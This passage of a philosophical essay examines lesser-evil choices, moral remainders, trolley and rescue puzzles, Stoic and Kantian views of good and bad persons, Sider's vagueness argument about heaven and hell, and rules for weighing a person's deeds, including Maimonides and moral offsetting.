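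The example shows that some distress depends on moral beliefs and is more than a dislike of killing. It doesn't show that the second man did wrong, all things considered. He knows that he helped to kill an innocent person, and this might be enough to explain why the blanks should not comfort him.

Most moral theorists think that an act is justified if and only if it is not wrong. Conklin rejects this and tries to make sense of acts that are both wrong and permissible. In Greek legend, Orestes had a duty to avenge his father and a duty not to kill his mother, who had murdered his father. Apollo told him that he should kill her. On Conklin's view, Orestes was justified in killing her, but it was still wrong.

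Conklin proposes that whether an act is wrong depends only on features of the act, while whether it is permissible also depends on the person's motives. Suppose two officers each torture a prisoner and find a bomb in a building. One wants only to save the people inside, but the other wants to do something cruel. Conklin could say that both acts are wrong but only the first is permissible.

This usage is consistent, but it changes the meaning of "wrong". In the terms used here, the acts Conklin calls wrong but permissible have a serious wrong-making feature that something else outweighs. Lane could agree that Orestes's act had such a feature, since killing one's mother always counts heavily against an act. Lane and Conklin disagree instead about whether Orestes should feel guilty and whether anyone should blame him.

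### Regret, guilt and what is still owed

Someone who makes the best available choice may still feel regret or guilt, or owe an apology or compensation. Philosophers call such a feeling or obligation a *moral remainder*. Williams and Walzer both treat it as evidence that the person did wrong.

A person who owes an apology or compensation has not necessarily done wrong. Suppose a woman finds a man having a heart attack in the street. Her phone is dead, so she breaks a window of her neighbour's empty house to reach a telephone, and the man survives. She did nothing wrong, but she should still apologize to the neighbour and offer to pay for the window.

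Her debt to her neighbour shows more than the loss of something valuable. If a storm had broken the window, she might have been sorry for him, but she would not have owed him anything. She owes him because she broke something he had a right to have left alone. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham (2019) explain such debts by saying that some duties are owed to particular people. If we break such a duty, we owe that person an apology, compensation or some symbolic repair, even if breaking it was the only way to avoid something worse. Walzer cites Robert Nozick's similar suggestion that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations.

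Guilt is harder to explain in this way, because feeling guilty involves believing that one has done wrong. If Sophie's guilt is fitting, she did wrong. But we can't tell whether it is fitting just from how bad she feels. Lane argues that the immediate distress may be the same in guilt and in other emotions, and that the thought accompanying it makes it guilt. Sophie wishes she had not had to give up a child, but this is different from thinking that she should have done something else.

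Several philosophers have tried to explain Sophie's distress without supposing that she did wrong. Kai Nielsen says that many people feel guilty when they are not. Lane finds this inadequate, because onlookers who know all the facts also think that distress in such cases is appropriate. Terrance McConnell suggests that the feeling is only regret that something bad has happened. Lane replies that Sophie's distress, unlike regret about a massacre in a distant country, is partly about what she herself did.

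Lane's own answer is *agent-regret*, Williams's term for the special regret people have about harm they caused, even when it was not their fault. Joe, the driver who hit a child through no fault of his own, should feel worse about it than a passer-by does, and he should want to do something for the child's family. Lane adopts the philosopher Susan Wolf's idea that taking responsibility for the results of what we do is a virtue, which Wolf leaves unnamed. Lane thinks the person who caused the harm and the person who suffered it should work out between them what is owed.

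This account fits Sophie well. If she said that her daughter's death was her fault, a good friend would tell her that it wasn't, and would not think less of her for grieving. The account fits Walzer's politician less well, since many people would think that a man who has ordered torture should feel guilty.

Perhaps this is because torture is so bad that it is always wrong, but there may be a simpler explanation. The prisoner only *probably* knows where the bombs are, and a leader with more time or imagination might have found them another way. Unlike Sophie, who knows exactly what her options are, the politician can never be sure that he had to order torture. Some of the guilt we expect of him may come from this doubt. He also chose to go into politics, where he could expect such decisions, as Walzer stresses.

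Rosalind Hursthouse, whose *On Virtue Ethics* Conklin cites, distinguishes whether someone made the right decision from whether the act deserves approval. In one of her examples, a man has persuaded two women to have his children by promising to marry each of them. He can marry only one, and it may be worse to abandon one woman than the other. If so, he makes the right decision when he marries the woman it would be worse to abandon, but he has no right to be satisfied with himself.

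The man created his own dilemma, as the poisoner did. Hursthouse also thinks a virtuous person can face a tragic dilemma through no fault of her own. Such a person would choose with great reluctance and pain, and whatever she did would be too terrible to call a good act. But Hursthouse denies that the virtuous person would be acting as a cruel or callous person does. Her life might never recover, but this would be a misfortune, not a sign of vice. This view lets us say that what Sophie had to do was terrible without saying that she did wrong.

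### Permitted but not required

Lazar and Graham hold that choosing the lesser evil can be permissible without being required. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many philosophers who believe in deontological duties think that a bystander may divert it. Lazar and Graham suspect that most of them would also say that she may leave it alone.

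Lazar and Graham think that diverting the trolley is optional even if the bystander will never see the result and will immediately forget what she did. Perhaps nobody has to risk being traumatized to save others, but that would not explain why diverting the trolley is optional in this case. They also don't think it is optional because the two options are too close to compare. Many people would say that diverting the trolley is optional even if it would save 20 people instead of five, and it is hard to believe that 15 extra lives make no difference to the comparison.

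Their own explanation is that the person on the side track has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. If the bystander *may* kill him to save five others, he already has less moral protection than he would like, and he has even less if she *must* kill him, because she then has no right to spare him. So a duty to kill him should require a greater benefit than a permission does.

They support this by pointing to what she would owe afterwards. If she was morally permitted to do nothing, she seems to owe his family more compensation than if she had been morally required to act.

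Helen Frowe disagrees, because she thinks people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost. She thinks this duty requires the bystander to divert the trolley. Lazar and Graham reply with a case in which the trolley is heading for Bill. Bob, who is on the side track, freely agrees to let someone divert it towards him, though he would prefer that nobody did. Bob has given up his right, so Frowe's principle implies that the bystander must kill him to save Bill. It seems more likely that the bystander is allowed to leave the trolley alone.

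This reply is good evidence against Frowe's principle as she states it, but weaker evidence about the original case, because the reply's example has only one life at stake on each track. Someone could agree that the bystander need not kill Bob to save Bill and still think she must kill one person to save five, or at least to save a thousand. Lazar and Graham accept that a large enough benefit would create a duty.

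### Keeping one's own hands clean

Some people refuse to do a lesser evil because they don't want to be the one who does it. Williams discusses this attitude in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. Someone with this attitude may say that other people will no doubt bring about evil, but at least it won't come about through him. A critic may reply that this person cares more about his own purity than about the victims.

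Whether this is fair depends on his reasons. In another of Walzer's cases, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. If the candidate refuses just because the man makes him feel unclean, Walzer thinks his feelings are not important. But he may also have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with keeping his hands clean. He may think the deal would betray supporters who trusted him to be honest, or suspect that he is tempted by ambition.

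Hill (1983), in *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil*, points out that in a world of fully conscientious people, we might still face dilemmas caused by nature, but we would never have to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. This might suggest that the greater evil is entirely the other person's responsibility. Alan Gewirth defended a principle of this kind with a case in which terrorists will explode a nuclear bomb in a distant city unless Abrams, a lawyer, tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists alone would then be responsible for the deaths in the city.

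Garcia Gibson (2018), in *Two views on political lesser evil*, gives a counterexample to Gewirth's principle. Aurora is about to run over Frank on purpose, and Frank can neither see nor hear her coming. If I can easily push him out of the way, I have a duty to do so, even though Aurora would be the one who killed him. So another person's wrongdoing does not remove all my responsibility for what I could prevent. Pushing Frank to safety is not evil, unlike torturing one's mother, but Gewirth himself agrees that we should break a minor promise if someone will otherwise kill hostages.

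Hill's own position is less strict than Gewirth's. As Garcia Gibson describes it, Hill thinks that we should do a lesser evil only to prevent a *substantially* greater one, and he gives four reasons:

- We want to treat other people with respect and care, and harming them goes against this desire.
- We want our actions to express our values.
- We need to know roughly what our duties are so that we can plan our lives.
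- Love and friendship depend on commitments that are nearly unconditional.

Garcia Gibson thinks the first two reasons apply equally to the people we fail to protect. If Abrams refuses to torture his mother out of respect for her, he shows little respect for the thousands who will die, and letting them die doesn't express that he values human life either. This is a good reply to someone who appeals only to integrity. But Hill could distinguish failing to help people from using someone's suffering to help them.

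Garcia Gibson accepts that the other two reasons apply in private life. A person who always had to do the lesser evil would be like a police officer who was never off duty. He would also be a strange friend, because the most he could promise is not to lie to you or beat you unless doing so prevented something worse elsewhere. But Garcia Gibson thinks politicians give up these protections when they take office, and so must always do the lesser evil. This seems too strong. Politicians agree to work long hours and not to favour their relatives, but it doesn't follow that they agree to torture people.

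Hill's reasons support a limit on how often we must do harm to prevent harm, but not the idea that avoiding wrongdoing ourselves matters more than anything else. If telling a murderer a small lie would save his victim, almost nobody would admire a person who told the truth and let the victim die.

Uncertainty is also a good practical reason for caution. Abrams would be certain that he was torturing his mother, but not that the terrorists would then keep their word. Garcia Gibson says we should allow for this by considering how likely the evil act is to succeed, and he warns that people tend to be overconfident about their plans, especially when they stand to gain from them. Someone who refuses to do the lesser evil for this reason is worried about making a terrible mistake rather than about getting his hands dirty.

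### Saving one child when you could save two

When someone refuses a harmless option, choosing the lesser of two harms is usually wrong, but choosing the greater may be permissible. Joe Horton discovered this puzzle, which Pummer (2019) discusses in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, lose both arms to save one child, or lose both arms to save both.

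It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. It seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other at no extra cost. Horton links these judgments with a principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one:

1. It is permissible to save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
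3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, we ought to do the first rather than the second.
4. Therefore you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The conclusion is hard to believe. If you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other, nobody should encourage you to let both die.

Horton rejects the first premise for people who are willing to lose their arms. If you would make the sacrifice to save one child, you can't use it as an excuse for not saving both. So you ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. Pummer raises two difficulties. Horton's solution implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others ever does more than duty requires, since anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it. It also seems to require less of selfish people. Suppose two people each save nobody. One agonizes over the choice and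 remains willing to give up her arms, while the other never considers it. Horton's view implies that only the first acted wrongly.

Pummer instead rejects the third premise, using a more extreme example. Pressing one button will save a hundred children. Pressing another will save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. It is permissible to press neither. It is wrong to save the hundred children and not the foot, because saving the foot requires no further sacrifice from you. But it would be absurd to say that if you are not going to save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die.

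Pummer concludes that saving only one child is *conditionally* permissible. It is wrong, because you could have saved both, but if you are not going to save both, you may save either one or neither. By contrast, a man who is going to commit murder *ought* to do it gently, because his only permissible alternative is not to kill. Someone who is not going to save both children may still save neither and keep her arms.

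The same pattern can occur when the cost falls on someone else. In a case from Lazar and Graham, a trolley is heading towards six people, one of whom is some way in front of the others. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, either before or after it hits the person in front:

| What the bystander does | Deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | Permissible |
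| Diverts the trolley late | 2 | Wrong |
| Diverts the trolley early | 1 | Permissible |

Diverting the trolley late is wrong because diverting it early would save another life and harm nobody else. But Lazar and Graham think diverting it late is better than doing nothing, which is permissible.

If these judgments are right, a wrong act can be better than a permissible one, so the seriousness of a wrong measures how far someone fell short of what they owed, not how much good they did. On the gap view, saving one child when you should have saved both is as serious as letting one child die when you could save her at no cost, while permissibly saving neither is not a wrong at all. If you tried only to keep your wrongs as small as possible, you would therefore keep your arms and let both children die.

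Morality requires the bank clerk to refuse the gang's demands, so he has no permissible alternative like keeping one's arms. If he is not going to refuse, he ought to hand over the savings and keep the address secret.

The flat view has a strange result for the person who gives up her arms to save one child and not the other. Saving only one is wrong, so on the flat view it is as serious as murdering both. A Stoic could deny that it is wrong, but then he would have to explain why she may let the other child die when she could save him without any further sacrifice.

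## Dividing people into good and bad with nothing between

Someone who gives up her arms to save one child but needlessly lets another die is hard to call simply good or bad. Most people would put her somewhere in between, which the two-grade view of persons doesn't allow.

On the moderate version of this view, everyone is either good or bad, but some bad people may be worse than others. On the strict version, everyone is either good or bad, and all bad people are equally bad. The Stoics held the strict version, and Kant probably held the moderate one.

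### The sage and the fool

The Stoics thought that only the sage is good and that everyone else is foolish and bad. Aristotle's followers recognized a state of moral improvement between virtue and vice. Diogenes Laërtius reports in *Vitae philosophorum* (Lives of the Philosophers) that the Stoics denied any such state exists.

In *De Finibus*, Cato defends this view by saying that a drowning man just below the surface can no more breathe than one at the bottom, an image Augustine later criticized. Cato adds that a puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as a newborn one, and that someone who has made progress towards virtue is likewise as wretched as someone who has made none. Cicero answers that these are not real comparisons. If they were, Plato, who was not yet a sage, would have been as blind in mind as Phalaris, a tyrant who supposedly roasted his enemies inside a bronze bull.

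Gerson thinks the Stoics partly meant to shock people. They thought the difference between the sage and any fool was so great that the differences among fools seemed trivial. But this is a reason to ignore those differences, not to deny that they exist, just as two hills may look equally low from an aeroplane even though a walker can easily tell which is higher.

The Stoics held that a wrong is exactly as bad as the state it comes from, so their view of acts depends on their view of people. They therefore can't also use the equality of wrongs to show that people are equally bad. They would say that the two bank clerks did equal wrong because neither was a sage. It would be circular to then argue that the clerks must be equally bad people because they did equal wrong.

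### Kant on what comes first

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant divided people into good and bad by whether they put morality or their own happiness first. He thought that everyone cares about both, but that a good person pursues happiness only as far as morality allows, while a bad person does what is right only as far as it suits him. Kant saw no third possibility, because either morality or happiness has to give way when they conflict.

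Kant also denied that anyone could be good in some parts of life and bad in others. The moral law applies to everything we do, so a man who is honest with his friends but cheats his customers has put something else above it. Kant mentions an English politician's remark that every man has his price. Kant thinks that if this is true, nobody is good. One man might betray a friend for £100 and another only for £1 million, but both would do it for enough money.

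Suppose we describe people by how much weight they give to morality compared with their own interests. One person might weigh moral reasons a thousand times as heavily as their own interests, and another only a tenth as heavily. Kant's division puts both in the same group, because both would do wrong if the reward were large enough. Only someone who would refuse every reward belongs in the other group. This is a difference in kind, but it separates at most a few people from everyone else.

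Kant could accept that some people on the bad side are worse than others. As Frierson's example of the packet of sweetener suggested, it takes much less to tempt some people than others. Kant also allowed that a human judge, who sees only how people behave, may call someone partly good and partly bad. The strict division applies when we judge people by the standard of pure reason, as God would. So even if Kant is right, his view does little to help us sort the people we know.

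### Whether the two flat claims need each other

Someone can think that all wrongs are equal without thinking that all wrongdoers are. One way is to count wrongs. Someone can also think that wrongs differ greatly and still recognize only two kinds of people, by calling a person good only if he has a spotless record. The table applies both methods to four people:

| Person | Wrongs done | All wrongs equal, and counted | Wrongs unequal, but only a spotless record is good |
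|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | None | 0 | Good |
| Ben | Missed one lunch | 1 | Bad |
| Carl | Missed three lunches | 3 | Bad |
| Dora | Killed one person | 1 | Bad |

Counting people's wrongs sorts them into three grades, even though every wrong counts the same. But it also makes Carl a worse person than Dora, which is very hard to believe. Anyone who thinks that all wrongs are equal therefore has a good reason not to grade people by counting their wrongs.

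The spotless-record method puts Dora in the same group as Ben, although her wrong was far more serious than his. The Catholic doctrine of mortal sin has a similar structure. *Eschatological Cutoffs* (Corabi, 2011) describes it as the view that people go to hell if and only if they die with at least one unforgiven mortal sin. Lesser sins, called venial sins, do not send anyone to hell. So people end up in one of two groups, even though some sins are much graver than others.

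Even if all wrongs are equally serious, we need another premise to conclude that all wrongdoers are equally bad, such as that people are only as bad as the worst thing they have done. Ben, Carl and Dora would then be equally bad. But someone who already thinks that killing is worse than missing lunch has no reason to accept this conclusion. The added premise is also doubtful, because it implies that a man who has murdered fifty people is no worse than a man who has committed one equally brutal murder.

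### Getting better without being less bad

The two-grade view seems to leave no room for moral progress. In his essay on how people can notice their own improvement, *Quomodo quis suos in virtute sentiat profectus* (translated in 1927), Plutarch argues that progress that removes no vice is not progress. A music student who remains completely ignorant of music is not learning, and a patient whose illness has not eased is not recovering. But on the Stoic view, a man may work for years to become better and still be as bad as ever until the moment he becomes perfect.

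The Stoics could answer that a person can come nearer to virtue without becoming any less bad. According to Gerson, they thought that people make progress by imitating the sage, which gradually brings their desires into agreement with reason. One fool can therefore be closer to wisdom than another, though both are equally guilty.

It is at least consistent to say that everyone is either good or bad and that some bad people are closer to being good than others. Suppose two people are trying to open a safe with a four-digit code. One has worked out three of the digits and the other has worked out none. Neither can open the safe, but the first is much closer.

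Plutarch's comparison with learning music still seems more apt than the comparison with a code, where knowing three digits gets you none of the money. Someone halfway through a piano course can already play some pieces, and moral improvement is usually like this. A man who has overcome his cruelty but not his greed is already a better father, even if he still cheats on his taxes.

Plutarch also accuses the Stoics of not believing their own doctrine. In their lectures they said that the wrongs of Aristides, an Athenian statesman famous for his justice, were equal to those of Phalaris, and that Plato was as hard-hearted as Meletus, who prosecuted Socrates. But in practice they avoided people like Phalaris and Meletus and quoted Plato and Aristides with respect.

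A Stoic could explain this by saying that Aristides was nearer to virtue than Phalaris, and much safer to live with. But then nearness to virtue serves most of the purposes that degrees of goodness serve for other people, such as choosing friends, teachers and leaders. The word "bad" doesn't help with these choices, because it applies to almost everyone.

The Stoic answer also makes it harder to explain why an ordinary person should try to improve. Cicero objects that, on the drowning image, progress doesn't make people any less miserable until they reach virtue. Since sages are very rare, most people who try to become virtuous will never succeed. A Stoic can say that they will treat others better along the way, but not that they will be better people.

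Plutarch finds the last step especially strange. A man who was the worst of men in the morning could be the best by evening. Plutarch says the man would surely notice such a change, yet the Stoics claimed that someone could become wise without realizing it.

Perhaps the change is hard to notice because the last step is small, like finding the last digit of the code. But then a man about to become a sage must already be very like one, and it is hard to believe that he is still as bad as Phalaris.

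### People who differ by a tiny step

Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, raises a similar problem for a common view of the afterlife. On this view, God sends everyone to heaven or hell, some people go to each, and those in heaven are much better off. Sider argues that a just God would not divide people in this way:

1. Any fair standard for dividing people depends on something that comes in degrees or has borderline cases.
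2. If the differences between people are small enough, any line will have two people who are almost exactly alike on opposite sides of it.
3. It is unjust to treat two people very differently if they are almost exactly alike in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore it would be unjust to divide such people between two very different fates.

Sider starts with a deliberately silly standard, the number of obscenities a person has uttered. If there is someone at every number from zero upwards, one more obscenity must at some point make the difference between heaven and hell. The same problem arises if God counts charitable gifts, or combines several kinds of good deed into one score.

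A believer may say that faith is what matters, and that people either have it or lack it. Sider replies that faith has borderline cases. A drunkard may sincerely repent every Sunday and relapse every Monday. A child may profess faith before he is old enough to understand it, and then live without it. Sider imagines a long row of people, from someone who clearly has faith to someone who clearly has none, in which each person's state of mind differs only slightly from the next person's. Somewhere in the row, one person goes to heaven while the next, whose state of mind is almost the same, goes to hell.

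Philosophers called epistemicists think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, though we can't know where they are. If so, there is an exact point at which faith ends, and God could use it to divide people. Sider answers that such a boundary would have little moral importance. Even if losing one particular hair makes a man bald, he has no more reason to mourn that hair than the one he lost the day before.

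Human institutions often have to draw arbitrary lines. A university may reject one applicant and accept another who is only slightly better, because it has a limited number of places and doesn't know everything about either of them. Neither reason could justify God in drawing an arbitrary line. When we judge people's characters, we often lack information, but there is no limit on how many people we can call good.

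Sider's argument is about how to treat people, so it does not refute every two-grade view. We can call Gallant good and Goofus bad just as we can say that one man is over six feet tall and another, a millimetre shorter, is under six feet. A defender of the moderate version can accept that Gallant is only slightly better than Goofus.

The strict version is harder to defend. The sage is supposed to be far better than Phalaris. If all bad people are equally bad, the sage must also be far better than someone who falls only slightly short of being a sage. The Stoics accepted this, but it is very hard to see what could make one person so much better than another who is almost the same.

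### Replies to Sider

Dougherty and Poston (2008), in *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, reply that there may be no people like Gallant and Goofus. God could have created a world with a moral gap between those who deserve heaven and everyone else. He would have a reason to hide the gap, since otherwise people might persecute those who seemed bound for hell.

To show how much we might miss, they describe two men who have lost their jobs. Each shoots his former boss and runs off with the petty cash. Brutal Bart is certain he is entitled to do this. Reluctant Ralph is barely convinced he has a right to the money, wishes he did not want to do it, and deeply regrets it afterwards. The men behave the same way but differ greatly in character.

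The example illustrates that behaviour is poor evidence of character. But we can easily imagine people between Bart and Ralph with slightly more or fewer doubts, so the example does not make a gap seem likely. Even if there is a gap, we can't see it, so we can't use it to decide who is good.

Miller and Haderlie (2020), in *Sider's Puzzle and the Mormon Afterlife*, add a moral objection. Suppose the line is at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and God has arranged for everyone to score either above 80 or below 20. He then can't let the people at the bottom improve much, because some would end up near the line. It would be odd if God could be fair only by stopping bad people from becoming much better.

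In *On Vague Eschatology*, Almeida (2008) argues that two people can be almost exactly alike even though one is definitely beyond redemption and the other is a borderline case whom God can still save. It could then be just to treat them very differently.

Small differences sometimes have large effects. If a bridge is already carrying as much as it can bear, one more suitcase may make it collapse. Perhaps characters have breaking points too, though it would take evidence to show this. But even if Goofus is past saving and Gallant is not, Goofus may be only slightly worse, just as a patient who is too ill to recover may be only slightly more ill than one who will survive.

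Corabi defends a sharp line between people with no unforgiven mortal sins and people with at least one. He compares three people:

- Manny has no unforgiven mortal sins.
- Moe has one.
- Jack has 127.

Manny has committed no mortal sins, Moe has committed one, and Jack has committed 127. Manny goes to heaven, and Moe and Jack go to hell. This may seem unfair, since Moe is only one sin away from Manny and 126 away from Jack. Corabi replies that we should compare the ratios between their records, not the differences. Jack has 127 times as many mortal sins as Moe, but no multiple of Manny's zero equals Moe's one. Corabi admits that this is only a loose way of saying that Moe has done a kind of thing that Manny has never done.

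Having done something once can be different in kind from never having done it. A man who has tortured one person has done something that most people never do. But the reply works only if there is also a sharp line between mortal sins and lesser ones. If a sin is mortal because of how much harm the person intended, there will be borderline cases, and Sider's problem will return.

Corabi suggests that whether a wrong is a mortal sin might depend instead on motives. Perhaps it is one only if the person acts without any respect for morality. He acknowledges the problem that, on this view, a hired killer who always shoots his victims between the eyes, because he thinks it wrong to cause needless suffering, would never commit a mortal sin.

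Another way to avoid Sider's conclusion is to give up the division into two. Joaquin's *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both* (2019) explores three ways of denying that everyone ends up in just one of two states. Miller and Haderlie object that a third state between heaven and hell only creates new borders, because someone would still just miss heaven and someone else would just fail to avoid hell.

They are right that a third group doesn't solve the problem, but it may make the problem smaller. If the difference between the best and worst treatment is 100 units, two groups require a jump of 100 at the line. Three evenly spaced groups require two jumps of 50, and 101 groups require jumps of 1. With enough groups, similar people receive similar treatment. This is close to what Sider recommends, giving up the idea of judgment or accepting shades of grey.

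Miller and Haderlie's own solution is that no one's place in the three heavenly kingdoms of Mormon belief is final. They argue that people in the lower kingdoms can always move up. In everyday life, too, calling Goofus bad and Gallant good is less harsh if we are willing to change our minds when Goofus improves.

### Good neighbours and moral heroes

Most of these replies assume that we can at least rank people from better to worse. Morton doubts this in *Good Citizens and Moral Heroes*. He claims that people who behave well in ordinary life are rarely the ones who do the right thing in extreme conditions, and concludes that the simply good person is a myth.

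He asks us to imagine two neighbours. The woman on the right returns borrowed tools, catches your dog when it escapes, and looks after your children when they come home to an empty house. The man on the left takes your tools without asking, sings loudly late at night, and leaves his rubbish where stray dogs can get at it. Then the government begins rounding up members of a minority and anyone who has defended them, including you. You have to go into hiding, and someone must take your children at once.

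Morton points out that the woman on the right, though the natural person to ask, may be so helpful because she likes other people's approval. If so, she may find it hard to defy the majority. The man on the left has never cared much what people think, so he may be more willing to take the risk.

Morton thinks that traits such as rebelliousness are only roughly and weakly correlated with resistance to atrocities, not that rudeness makes people brave. He acknowledges that he has no data and would welcome some. So his claim that good citizens and moral heroes are usually different people goes well beyond his evidence. But the story does make it plausible that kindness in small matters is little evidence of courage in a crisis, which is a weaker claim.

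Morton thinks that our moral standards also change with the stakes. When little is at stake, we care most about whether people cooperate. Missing an appointment on a whim seems morally worse than making an unkind remark about someone's appearance. But when the stakes rise, we care more about whether people mean others harm. Grinding a cigarette into someone's face is worse than breaking a promise to buy his house. At the extreme, a president might break a treaty to keep his country out of a disastrous war, and we would hardly compare him to a sadistic murderer.

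If this is right, there may be no fact about which neighbour is the better person overall. The woman is better by the standards of ordinary life, and the man may be better by the standards that matter in a crisis. It would be a mistake to call them equally good, for the same reason that it is a mistake to call two incomparable wrongs equally serious. If the neighbours were equally good, the man would become the better person overall by becoming slightly more considerate, but that change would not automatically make him better overall.

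The Stoics would have replied that both of Morton's neighbours are fools, and that a real sage would return your tools and also hide your children. Kant could say that the woman's helpfulness never showed whether she put morality or her own comfort first, because she had never had to choose between them. Both replies are consistent with everything Morton describes, but neither would help you decide which neighbour to turn to.

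You could still give each neighbour a single grade by averaging how they act across many situations. The average might be useful for some purposes, such as choosing whom to thank in a speech. But if the woman and the man had the same average, you would still need to know which of them would hide your children.

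## Judging a person by the whole record of deeds

Averaging is only one way to turn a person's deeds into a single grade. Different methods can produce opposite verdicts on the same deeds.

We can compare three hypothetical people. Liam has told twenty small lies. Gwen killed a man for his money and, years later, gave an inheritance to a charity, which used it to save nineteen lives. Ravi, a surgeon, killed a man whose organs then saved five patients. None of them has done anything else of moral importance. We will assume for now that Ravi acted wrongly, as most deontologists would say.

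### Five rules for combining deeds

The rules need weights, and the ones used here are only illustrative. They use the unit from Hurka's examples of killing, so saving a life counts as 1 and a killing that saves nobody counts as 20. A small lie counts as 0.1. Ravi's killing counts as 20 if the lives it saved don't make it less serious, 15 if they count in full, and 17.5 if they count at half value. Higher scores are worse.

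| Rule | Liam | Gwen | Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the wrongs | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Add the wrongs by weight | 2 | 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Add by weight, then subtract good deeds | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Go by the worst deed | 0.1 | 20 | 15 to 20 |
| Call anyone bad whose wrongs add up to 10 or more | Good | Bad | Bad |

Counting equal wrongs makes Liam by far the worst of the three, which almost nobody will believe.

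Adding by weight puts him well below the two killers. Ravi is as bad as Gwen if the five lives don't reduce the weight of his killing, and up to a quarter less bad if they do. If it was permissible to kill one person to save five, Ravi did no wrong, and he doesn't rank below either of the others under any of the rules.

The trouble with adding wrongs is that small ones can add up to a large one. On this scale, two hundred small lies weigh as much as a murder, so a man who tells one a day will match Gwen in less than seven months. If each lie weighs 0.001 instead, he will still match her after about 55 years. Someone who thinks that no number of small lies could equal a murder cannot add them on the same scale.

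Subtracting good deeds gives a stranger result. Gwen's gift reduces her score from 20 to 1, so she ranks as the best of the three, and Ravi, who killed for a much better reason, ranks as the worst. Ravi's five lives are also easy to count twice. If they have already reduced the weight of his killing from 20 to 15, subtracting them again as a good deed would lower his score to 10.

If we judge people by their worst deed, no number of lies adds up to a murder, but repetition doesn't count either. Liam could tell ten thousand more small lies and be judged no worse. The threshold rule counts repetition, but under it Liam goes from good to bad at his hundredth lie. Its verdicts also depend on where we set the threshold. With a threshold of 16, Ravi is good if the lives he saved count in full and bad if they count at half their value.

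### Merits and sins on a scale

Rabbis discussed such rules long ago to understand how God judges people. In an early version, translated in the Posen Library's *Weighing Good Deeds and Sins*, a person with mostly good deeds inherits the garden of Eden, and a person with mostly transgressions inherits Gehenna, the place of punishment. Read literally, this is a counting rule. Rabbi Yosi bar Ḥanina made it more merciful by suggesting that God removes one document listing a person's transgressions so that the merits outweigh the remaining transgressions.

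In the twelfth century, the Jewish philosopher and jurist Moses Maimonides wrote in his code of law, translated in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Repentance.3.3*, that a person with more merits than sins is righteous, one with more sins than merits is wicked, and one with equal amounts is a *beinoni*, someone in between. Maimonides explains that God weighs merits and sins by their size as well as their number, so one merit can outweigh many sins, and vice versa.

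Maimonides adds that only God knows how to weigh merits against sins. He describes the kind of rule involved but not the weight of each deed, so nobody could use it to grade a neighbour. He still advises people to think of themselves always as evenly balanced between merit and sin, so that their next deed will decide the verdict.

Maimonides's full account is more complicated than a sum. God at first leaves out a person's first two sins, and adds them back only if the remaining sins outweigh the merits. On this rule alone, Gwen would have nothing to answer for, since she has committed only one murder. But Maimonides also lists people who have no share in the world to come, including murderers, slanderers, informers and people who deny certain religious doctrines. A murderer can get off this list by repenting, even at the end of life, but not by accumulating merits. Gwen would therefore have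 no share in the world to come unless she repented, even though she saved nineteen lives.

Two further details show that Maimonides cared about more than the total. He holds that people who come to regret their good deeds lose all the merit they earned from them. He also repeats a warning of earlier sages that people who often commit lesser wrongs, such as embarrassing a colleague in public, can lose their share in the world to come. In both cases, the judgment seems to depend partly on what the deeds show about the person.

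### Making up for a wrong with a good deed

Gwen's gift raises the question of whether good deeds can cancel bad ones at all. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting*, discusses Jeff, who used to be a vegetarian out of concern for the harm meat production does to animals. Jeff then works out that giving an extra $200 a year to animal charities would prevent as much harm as his eating meat would cause. He would rather pay than give up meat, so he eats meat and makes the donation. Foerster assumes for the sake of the example that eating meat without offsetting it is wrong.

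Foerster counts this as offsetting only because it meets three conditions:

- The bad act still does harm even when the person also does the good one. Leaving a child at soccer practice would be wrong if nobody picked her up later, but collecting her does not *offset* leaving her there, because she comes to no harm.
- The person could have done the good act without the bad one. If you can reach five people in danger only by stepping on someone's foot, saving them does not offset stepping on the foot.
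- The person does the good act in order to offset the bad one.

The second condition distinguishes Ravi's case from Gwen's. Ravi could not have saved his five patients without killing, so the lives he saved bear on how serious the killing was, or whether it was wrong. Gwen could have given away her inheritance without killing anyone, so her gift cannot be a reason for the murder. If the gift counts in her favor at all, it counts as a separate deed in her record.

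A good deed might either make it permissible for Jeff to eat meat or leave the act wrong but keep him from becoming a morally worse person overall. Foerster calls the second effect "offsetting blameworthiness", although it concerns how good the person is overall and not only how much blame one act deserves.

Whether a good deed can make another act permissible depends on the moral theory. On Kant's theory it usually cannot, because helping one person does not change the fact that you used another merely as a means. But Kant thinks some duties allow choice. If you must help people sometimes but not always, you may be free to refuse one person because you have already helped another. A theory that requires people to do enough good over a whole lifetime lets good deeds offset other acts more generally, but one that requires each act to do enough good does not.

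Consequentialists who require the best outcome disagree about what to compare an act with. Some ask whether it belongs to the best set of acts the person could perform. On this view, eating meat is still wrong, because Jeff could give up meat and also donate the $200. Others compare what will happen if he eats meat with what would actually happen if he didn't. They must say that Jeff may eat meat if he would otherwise keep the $200. By the same reasoning, the murder Gwen committed was permissible if she would never have given away her inheritance otherwise, since one person died and nineteen lived. Foerster notes that some philosophers treat such results as a reason to reject the theory.

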